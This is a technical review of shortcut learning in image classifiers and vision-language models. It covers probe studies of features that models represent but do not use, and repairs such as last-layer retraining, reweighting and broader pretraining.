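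Noise can increase or reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits and found that the networks learned colour quickly and the digits later. Adding random noise to the images increased the reliance on colour, probably because it obscured the digit more than the colour. Smaller batches, which make the updates noisier, reduced that reliance. Their theory likewise predicts that training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut and that small batches favour the core feature. The theory assumes that the network already contains separate core and shortcut subnetworks. Qiu and colleagues observed such subnetworks in small networks but did not prove that they must form.

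## The same question in language and vision-language models

In a Waterbirds network, a single linear layer predicts the class from the representation, so fitting a new linear layer can show which features the old one didn't use. In a vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, a whole language model takes the place of that layer. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a projector converts them into a form the language model can take as input, and the language model processes them together with the question.

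In these models, "present but unused" means that a probe on the internal activations gets the right answer when the model's output is wrong. This can happen for more reasons than in a classifier. The Waterbirds last layer receives bird and background in one vector and gives the background too much weight. A language model also has to interpret the question, find the relevant part of the picture and carry the result to the last position in the text, where it produces its answer. Any of these steps can fail without a shortcut, so a gap between probe and output doesn't show that the model neglected a feature in favor of an easier one, as in Waterbirds.

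### Direct readouts that beat the model's answers

By 2024, researchers were looking for information that language and vision-language models represent but don't use. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) is about how language models internally represent their hallucinations, the false statements they make up. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), linear probes on the vision encoders of two small models reached at least 99.47% accuracy on two tasks, one about two circles and the other counting intersections in line charts.

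*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on six tasks. They used models whose vision encoders had stayed frozen during training, so a direct readout and the language model started from the same activations. In three of the tasks, one picture has a marked point, a second has four lettered points, and the model has to say which letter matches. The readout needs no training for these tasks. It picks the lettered point whose activations are most similar to those at the marked point. Only the depth task needed a trained readout, which they fitted to other images.

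These are the accuracies, in percent, for DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without labels or text. The number of options determines the chance level.

| Task | Chance | Direct readout | Model's answer | Model's answer to a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match the same point in two views of a scene | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
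| Match parts with the same function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Say which object is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match the style of a painting | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the different object among three or four | 25–33 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

The information remained available on the way to the language model's answer, since the same kind of readout mostly kept working on the projector's output and throughout the language model, although its performance fell sharply in the last layer for two tasks. Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, using 5,000 examples per task and the same number of trainable weights each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks.

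The readout has an unfair advantage because its designer chose which points to compare and how, while the language model has to infer this from the question. Poor phrasing is probably not the main problem, since adding trained vectors to the prompt helped only a little. But a model can interpret a question correctly and still have no procedure for comparing two points.

Fu and colleagues attribute the errors to the language model's own biases. With a blank image, the models chose each answer letter about as often as they did with the real one. But this doesn't show whether a preference for certain letters outweighs the visual evidence or no usable evidence arrives, leaving only the preference to determine the answer. The letter frequencies would look the same in either case.

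### Counting errors with nothing to compete

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained separate probes to predict three things from a language model's activations during arithmetic: the right answer, the model's own answer, and whether that answer was wrong. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) applied this design to counting in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*. They showed four vision-language models pictures of one to nine objects on a white background and probed the last text position, from which the model answers.

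InternVL2-1B, the smallest model, gave the right number for only 24% to 30% of these pictures, depending on the set. Probes for the true count generally scored above 80% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications, except for a probe that had to express the count as a single number on a line. The true count also became readable at earlier layers than the model's eventual answer.

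El-Shangiti and colleagues tested whether InternVL2-1B's later layers could respond to what the probe had found. They shifted the model's activations from the probe's direction for the wrong answer towards its direction for the right one. On one set of pictures, accuracy rose from about 27% to about 46%, while shifts in random directions did not help. They had to know the true count to choose the shift, so the experiment shows that the model can act on this direction, but not that it had worked out the answer itself. The probes may also have had an easier task than counting, because all objects were the same size and the total coloured area was therefore a good clue to their number.

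Even if the probes did read a count, these pictures contained no cue for a wrong one. No animal had an unexpected number of legs, and no background was correlated with the answer "four". The model might still prefer some numbers over others, but the more natural reading is that it had the count and its later layers failed to turn it into an answer. Retraining the last layer in Waterbirds doesn't have to fix this kind of failure, because the information already reaches that layer.

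### Pictures that contradict the familiar answer

To find the kind of neglect seen in Waterbirds, we need pictures in which an easy cue points to the wrong answer, such as a picture of a three-legged ostrich. In ordinary data, a model can answer "two legs" just by recognising an ostrich, so the species is the shortcut and the legs in the picture are the core feature.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of such pictures, each with an ordinary version, an edited version and one question for both. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both pictures. They also found that the edit raised the output score of the true count relative to the familiar one by an average of 0.30, which multiplies the odds between them by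 only 1.35.

Zhou and colleagues trained a probe for the count at every layer. For each error in which the model gave the familiar number, they looked for a layer where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out data and gave the true count a probability above one half, before the familiar number took a permanent lead. They found one in 49.8% of these errors for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar number. Competition would produce this order of events, but the probes were nonlinear and the researchers could pick any layer that passed, so the figures don't measure what a single linear layer could recover. In the other errors, the count may never have become readable, or it may have narrowly missed the threshold.

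We also lack a control that uses animals with no familiar number of legs. The ordinary pictures don't show that the model can count legs, because the familiar number is the correct answer for them. The plain objects of El-Shangiti and colleagues come closest to such a control, and the models they tested often miscounted those too. Some of the errors on ostriches may therefore come from weak counting, which is hidden when the model answers with the familiar number.

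Colour makes a cleaner test, since models are good at naming it. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten vision-language models recoloured objects, such as a blue banana, and compared the pictures where a model favoured the colour it was shown with those where it favoured the usual colour. If poor encoding caused the errors, the colour should be harder to read in the second group. Linear probes a tenth of the way into the network did about equally well on both, with an AUC above 0.86. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

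A second measurement mostly agrees. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took the distance between a model's activations for the ordinary and recoloured pictures as a sign of how strongly it encoded the change. For InternVL2, the average distance was 44.0 in the 281 pictures where it favoured the shown colour and 45.8 in the 212 where it favoured the usual one. For LLaVA-v1.5, though, the distance was about a sixth smaller where it favoured the usual colour, so weaker encoding may have contributed to its errors. The researchers also report that success correlates much more strongly with the gap between the two colours' scores in the final layer (0.847) than with the strength of encoding (0.198). The first correlation is expected, because that gap almost determines the model's answer.

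This is the best evidence that vision-language models can represent a feature but fail to use it, as in Waterbirds. The model detects the same kind of feature about equally well in both groups, but in one group a known competing feature determines the output.

The picture can also override general knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) asked five models what colour an object usually is while showing it in the wrong colour. Accuracy was 92% to 96% with ordinary pictures but 18% to 56% with recoloured ones, as the models reported the colour they saw. Whether the picture or general knowledge has more influence therefore depends on the question as well as on the model.

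Lietzow and colleagues removed a competing influence on the answer rather than training probes. When a model correctly gave the usual colour, they switched off between 2.5% and 4.8% of its attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Between 68% and 96% of the answers then changed to the colour in the picture. When the question was about the picture, switching off the same heads changed at most 7.5% of the answers. The experiment resembles the one with birds on grey backgrounds, where the bird determined the answer once nothing competed with it, except that here the correct answer required disregarding the picture.

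### Where the visual information sits

A language model's representation is spread over many positions, which complicates any claim about unused information. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced activations from a recoloured picture with activations from the ordinary one, partway through the network. Replacing them at every position switched the answer to the usual colour in 60% to 84% of cases, while replacing only the last position switched it in at most 1%. At that depth, the colour information that would decide the answer was still at the image positions.

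Zhou and colleagues replaced only the last position, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the effect was small in the middle layers and more than tripled at layer 27, almost entirely during the attention step. They conclude that a readable count has little influence until late in the network. But when they changed the last position in a middle layer, later layers could still get information about the original picture from the other positions. The network may have had another copy of the count, so the small effect in the middle layers doesn't show that it had no use for the count.

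These experiments also can't show whether training suppressed a feature. Testing that would require comparing the model with one trained on data without the shortcut, in which ostriches have all numbers of legs, and nobody has pretrained such a model.

### A closer relative of Waterbirds

Some vision-language models, such as CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2, classify pictures without passing the image representation to a language model. They turn a picture into one vector and a caption into another, and choose the class name whose vector is most similar to the picture's. The class-name vectors act as the weights of a classifier's last layer, without being fitted to the dataset.

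Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report that CLIP and SigLIP 2 both do badly on Waterbirds when used in this way. CLIP's average accuracy was 74.5% and its worst-group accuracy was 51.3%, while SigLIP 2 scored 72.4% and 50.9%. Yet retraining a last layer by DFR came close to the best method they tried, which retrains the encoder and exceeds 90% accuracy in the worst group. The vector must therefore already have contained information about the bird in a form a linear layer could use.

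Zaazou and Thomas also placed cut-out objects on random backgrounds and compared the vector for the whole picture with the sum of the vectors for its parts. The cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, against about 0.75 or less for networks of the same design trained on ImageNet labels. So the background remains a separate contribution that can outweigh the object, much as in the Waterbirds network whose scores Kirichenko and colleagues decomposed. Part of the low accuracy may still be because "waterbird" describes some of the birds poorly.

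### What a probe prefers and what a fine-tuned model prefers

The probes so far were trained on labels for the feature of interest. If either of two features could explain the training labels, which one does a probe learn, and which one does a fine-tuned language model learn?

Researchers tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and 37 features of text, including its language, its tone and whether it contains lies. They trained classifiers to distinguish, for example, Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that gives Spanish prose the same label as Spanish code has learned to classify by language rather than by whether the text is code. They ran 1,326 such tests, each using both a linear probe on activations averaged over the passage and a fine-tuned copy of the whole model.

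For each method they could give every feature a single number, its strength, such that

preference for feature A over feature B ≈ strength(A) − strength(B)

The preference is the classifier's average log-odds of following A when the two disagree. Strengths fitted to the other pairs predicted the winner of a held-out pair 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning. But the rank correlation between the two sets of strengths was only 0.63.

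A probe's choice is mostly a matter of size. Let *a* be the vector by which a change from English to Spanish shifts the average activations, and *b* the vector for a change from prose to code. A strongly regularised probe trained on Spanish code against English prose points roughly along *a* + *b*. Spanish prose lies in the direction *a* − *b* from the centre, so its score is proportional to

(*a* + *b*) · (*a* − *b*) = ‖*a*‖² − ‖*b*‖²

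The probes relied on whichever feature moved the activations more, the same bias towards large variance that Holstege and colleagues found in last layers. The fine-tuned models' choice of feature depended much less on how much each feature moved the activations. They relied on many planted triggers, such as a random string inserted once, far more than the triggers' small effect on the average activations would suggest. When the prompt named the feature to classify by, the fine-tuned models usually relied on it more, while the probes hardly changed.

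A probe's preference is therefore a poor guide to what a fine-tuned model will rely on, though how poor depends on where the probe is applied. In three other language models, the strengths from passage-averaged probes correlated with Qwen's fine-tuning strengths at 0.65 to 0.71. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.89 for probes on the final position, where the model is about to answer. AI agents did much of the coding, and the researchers estimate about an 80% chance that their overall account is right.

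These contests include a competing feature, unlike most of the comparisons between probes and outputs, but they do not test whether the less favored feature can still be decoded. Both classifiers learned from data in which the two features always agreed, so the results show only which feature each method favors. A model fine-tuned to follow Spanish may represent code as well as it did before, or fine-tuning may have degraded that representation. Testing this would require a second probe, fitted to the fine-tuned model's activations on passages where language and code vary independently.

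## What each diagnosis implies for repair

Replacing the last layer takes far less compute than retraining the extractor, so it is worth checking whether the harder features are missing or present and ignored before trying to repair a network.

### A diagnostic procedure

The controls from the earlier experiments fit together into four steps.

1. Fit a new last layer to the frozen representation, using held-out data in which every group is equally common. The gain in worst-group accuracy over the old layer is the error that better last-layer weights can remove.
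2. Fit the same kind of layer to the network as it was before training on the task. If the trained network does better, training improved the core feature. If it does worse, training suppressed it.
3. Fit the same kind of layer to a network that learned only the shortcut. If the trained network does no better than this one, it learned nothing more about the core feature than the shortcut alone would have taught it.
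4. Train another network on equally many examples in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label, and give it a new last layer too. If it is still ahead, the difference comes from the representation.

Kirichenko and colleagues supply most of the numbers for two datasets. These are worst-group accuracies, in percent, for networks that started from ImageNet weights:

| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
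|---|---|---|
| Standard training, old last layer | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Standard training, new last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet weights only, new last layer | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Shortcut only, new last layer | not measured | not measured |
| Trained on data without the shortcut | 91.9 | 85.6 |

On Waterbirds, the new last layer adds 18 points, which puts the network a point above one trained with balanced backgrounds. This looks like almost pure neglect, so the obvious repair is to keep the new layer. The comparison slightly favors the repaired network, though, because the one trained with balanced backgrounds kept its original last layer. When Tsoy and Konstantinov treated the two feature extractors equally and used a stronger shortcut, a last layer trained on clean data left an error of about 7.4%, against 2.1% for a network trained entirely on clean data.

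On CelebA the new layer adds 41 points and beats the same layer on ImageNet features by 15, so training clearly improved the representation of hair colour. The bottom row is a poor baseline here because it comes from training on a small subset with groups of equal size. The training set has only 1,387 blond men, so that subset holds 5,548 of the 162,770 images. Training on all the biased data gave better results than training on 3% of it without the bias, but the bias could still have done damage.

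The third step is missing for both datasets, as Kirichenko and colleagues ran that control only on Dominoes images. With all four results in hand, the choice of repair would look roughly like this:

| Result | Diagnosis | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The new layer far outperforms the old one and matches the clean network | Neglect | The last layer |
| The new layer helps, but the clean network is well ahead | Neglect and a damaged representation | The last layer, then the extractor if the rest matters |
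| The new layer does worse than on the pretrained network | Suppression | The extractor, or go back to the pretrained one |
| The new layer does no better than on the baselines, and the clean network does well | Failure to learn | The extractor and its training data |
| The clean network does badly too | Probably not the shortcut | The amount of data, or the pretraining |

### Repairing neglect with fewer group labels

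DFR requires knowing the background as well as the bird in every image used to fit the new layer. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the network's own mistakes instead. (This is a different Qiu from the first author of *Complexity Matters*.) They train the network on 80% of the training data and then run it on the other 20%. The weight of a held-out example combines the factor e^(−γ*p*), where *p* is again the probability the network gives to the correct class, with a correction for class size:

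e^(−γ*p*) / (number of held-out examples in its class)

The method computes the example weights once, then refits the last layer to the weighted examples, with a penalty for moving far from the layer's old parameters. The setting γ controls how much extra weight poorly predicted examples get.

A fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains about 959 images. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 when bird and background match and 0.25 when they don't, and let γ be 4. The weights below are relative to that of a landbird on land:

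| Group | Images | Share of images | Weight per image | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 73% | 1 | 27% |
| Landbird on water | 37 | 4% | 16.4 | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 11 | 1% | 54.6 | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 211 | 22% | 3.3 | 27% |

The groups end up with nearly equal weight, although nobody labelled the backgrounds. A weakness is that eleven images now carry almost a quarter of the weight, which is one reason for the penalty on moving far from the old layer. Real predictions vary within each group, and Qiu and colleagues measured a rougher balance on Waterbirds, where the four groups had 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the weight at γ = 4.4.

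The method fails to balance the groups in CelebA. Blond men have the lowest accuracy, but blond women have the second lowest and are about 14 times as numerous. Raising γ therefore moves most of the weight to blond women, and accuracy falls in one of the other groups before blond men get enough weight. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small network to choose the most balanced weights it could from the predictions and class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. Refitting the same layer with weights based on the true groups reached 86% accuracy in the worst group, so the problem was the weights rather than the features.

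A low probability for the labelled class can also mean that the label is wrong. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) try to get around this with selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). The best version of SELF uses disagreement between two copies of the network.

1. Save a copy of the network early in training, and train the original to the end.
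2. Run both on held-out examples, which need no labels yet, and measure how far their predicted probabilities differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).
3. Pick the examples with the largest differences and ask someone for their class labels.
4. Fine-tune the final network's last layer on those examples, with the classes balanced.

If the final network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 and the early copy gives it 0.2, the divergence is 1.15. If the early copy gives it 0.8, the divergence is 0.04. Networks tend to fit simple patterns first, so the early copy should rely more on the background, and the two should differ most on mismatched images. On CivilComments, the final network relies more on the shortcut, and accuracy in the worst group falls as training continues. Selecting examples by disagreement doesn't depend on which copy relies more on the shortcut. On CivilComments it reached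 79.1% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 65.8% when LaBonte and colleagues selected the early copy's mistakes.

Here are the worst-group accuracies for both methods, in percent. The DFR baselines differ between the two papers because LaBonte and colleagues ran their own version of DFR, while Qiu and colleagues took their DFR figures from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Source | Method | Labels used to fit the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
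|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | DFR | Groups and classes | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |
| | Automatic Feature Reweighting | Classes | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| LaBonte and colleagues | DFR | Groups and classes | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 |
| | Class-balanced retraining | Classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 64.7 |
| | SELF, by disagreement | Classes, for under 3% of examples | 93.0 | 83.9 | 70.7 |

The Waterbirds results are little evidence about SELF, because the held-out Waterbirds images already show each kind of bird equally often on land and water. CelebA is a harder test. Using all the held-out data with balanced classes gave 73.7%, a small random selection gave 80.2%, and selection by disagreement gave 83.9%. The random selections varied by more than six points between runs, so the advantage of disagreement over random selection could be luck. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that group balance doesn't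 fully explain the results and that the particular examples selected may matter.

When they fine-tuned the last layer on misclassified MultiNLI examples, the model still got nearly all of those examples wrong. They take this as evidence that the examples are too difficult to learn without changing the features. I would not rely heavily on this result, because this version scored 72.2% in the worst group, slightly more than selection by disagreement, so the new layer must have learned something useful from the examples.

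### How much of the network to refit

Refitting more layers on the same balanced data didn't help on Waterbirds, and Kirichenko and colleagues found the same on CelebA:

| Layers refitted | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Last two layers | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Last block | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| All layers, from scratch | 35.6 | 77.8 |

On Waterbirds, the collapse in the bottom row is mostly because a network that starts from random weights has too few pictures to learn from. Hair colour is evidently easier to learn. The held-out CelebA data include only 182 blond men, so a balanced set has at most 728 images, yet a network trained only on such a set beat the standard network's 46.9% by 31 points. When balanced data are scarce, the practical rule is to refit as few layers as the diagnosis allows.

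### When pooling mixes the features

Intervening at the last layer is sometimes slightly too late, because average pooling has already merged the core feature with the shortcut, as Chew and Wang found on Dominoes images. Suppose one entry of the representation comes from a feature map with two positions, the shortcut's value *s* at the top and the core feature's value *c* at the bottom. Pooling gives (*s* + *c*)/2. A waterbird on land, with *s* = −1 and *c* = 1, and a landbird on water, with *s* = 1 and *c* = −1, both give zero, so no last layer can use that entry to distinguish them.

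Deep Attention Reweighting replaces the average with a weighted sum:

*h*ⱼ = Σ *a*ⱼ(position) × *A*ⱼ(position)

Here *A*ⱼ is the map for entry *j*, and a small attention module computes the weights *a*ⱼ separately for each image. Average pooling is the special case in which all the weights are equal. In the example, weights of 0 and 1 would recover *c* exactly. Chew and Wang freeze the convolutional layers and train only this module and the last layer, on 1,000 balanced images. These are the average accuracies on the mismatched groups, in percent, for a ResNet-18 that started from random weights:

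| Dataset | New last layer | New pooling and last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Spawrious (dog breeds, backgrounds) | 94.6 | 98.6 |
| Waterbirds | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| SpuCo Animals (animals, backgrounds) | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| CelebA | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| UrbanCars (cars, backgrounds and nearby objects) | 87.1 | 89.7 |

The gains are modest but appear on all six datasets. Extra trainable weights don't explain them, because on SpuCo Animals Chew and Wang also refitted the last convolutional layer, and this helped less even though that layer has more weights than the attention module. The small improvement on Waterbirds suggests that pooling was not the main obstacle there. Without pretraining, the extractor may have learned too little about birds.

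### Putting a missing feature into the representation

Broader pretraining is the best-supported repair, at least for photographs. Izmailov and colleagues replaced the usual ResNet-50 with larger ConvNext networks, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. After standard training and a new last layer, the best of them reached 97.2% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 92.2% in CelebA. Part of the gain may come from the architecture, which changed along with the pretraining.

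Pretraining doesn't remove the need for a new last layer. Among the 78 networks trained on CelebA, the highest worst-group accuracy with the original last layer was 51%. Pretraining also requires a large dataset, which is easy to overlook because someone else has usually done the pretraining. If no large dataset covers the core feature, as may be the case for an unusual medical sign, there is no suitable pretrained network to download.

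Diversity methods try to get more features out of the same training data. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a set of similar models together and penalise them for having aligned input gradients, meaning that their outputs respond to the same changes in the input. If one model's score is *s*, its gradient with respect to (*s*, *c*) is (1, 0). The dot product with a second model's gradient is 1 if that model's score is also *s*, but 0 if its score is *c*, because its gradient is then (0, 1). The penalty therefore favours a set in which some model uses the harder feature, *c*.

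Teney and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on biased image data and on new visual domains. Their method requires training several models and then choosing between them, and the training data may give no reason to prefer one. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, instead collect the features in one network. They alternate between training rounds that stop the network from reusing features it has already found and rounds that combine all the features found so far, so their method also requires training several times.

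Diversity probably matters most when the shortcut predicts every training label correctly. LaBonte and colleagues note that two related methods, which maximise disagreement between predictors, were designed for that case and do worse when the training data contain some counterexamples. This fits the Dominoes results, where standard training learned the core feature once the digit was wrong 1% of the time.

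Changing the training objective can also help. When Chew and Wang trained an extractor with *Gradient Starvation*'s penalty on large scores, both a new last layer and the attention module worked better on top of it. The experiments in *Gradient Starvation* measured only the network's outputs, so this is useful evidence that the penalty can also improve the representation.

The most direct repair is to train on data in which the shortcut fails. Kirichenko and colleagues did this by balancing the backgrounds in Waterbirds, but training a new last layer works about as well there. The case for new data is stronger when the feature extractor is at fault. This was true of Tsoy and Konstantinov's randomly initialised networks, where retraining only the last layer on clean data left more than twice the error of training the whole network on clean data. Similarly, training a whole ImageNet network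 on stylised images raised its shape bias far more than training only the last layer on them.

Balancing the backgrounds meant replacing them in roughly 2,160 of the 4,795 pictures, which is easy with pasted birds and much harder with chest X-rays. Discarding examples until the groups are equal takes less work, but it can remove data the network needs to learn the feature. Equalizing the groups in MultiNLI leaves 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs, and a network trained on such a subset scored 68.9% in the worst group, compared with 74.7% for DFR. If wrong labels caused the suppression, freezing some pretrained features, as Freeze then Train does, may be a better use of effort than collecting more examples with the same errors.

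### Someone has to name the shortcut

These repairs seem to depend on somebody already knowing what the shortcut is, and they do when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly. In one experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, bird and background always match, so the images and labels are the same whether the task is to recognise birds or backgrounds. A network can't learn from such data which of the two it will be tested on. Teney and colleagues point out more generally that generalising beyond the training distribution requires information beyond ordinary training examples.

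A network that relies on an imperfect shortcut gets some examples wrong. Automatic Feature Reweighting uses these mistakes, but it has to assume that they are mostly counterexamples to the shortcut and not mislabelled pictures. Class balancing instead assumes that the worst group belongs to a rare class. This works on CelebA, where balancing the classes raised the worst-group accuracy of a retrained layer from 41.9% to 73.7%. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal in size, the accuracy went from 64.6% to 64.7%. Hill and colleagues attribute the success of such methods to the group balance they create indirectly.

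A repair can work with very few group labels. Qiu and colleagues used them only to choose their settings, and on Waterbirds five labelled examples were enough for nearly the full gain. DFR overfitted the same five examples and did worse than standard training. Whitening and the reconstruction penalty use no group labels to fit the last layer, but they can't target a particular shortcut.

Even with only five labelled examples, someone has to think of labelling the background. Worst-group accuracy has the same limitation, because it covers only the groups that somebody has defined. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car. A researcher who had noticed only the background could balance the data across backgrounds, refit the last layer and report good worst-group accuracy while the network still relied on the object.
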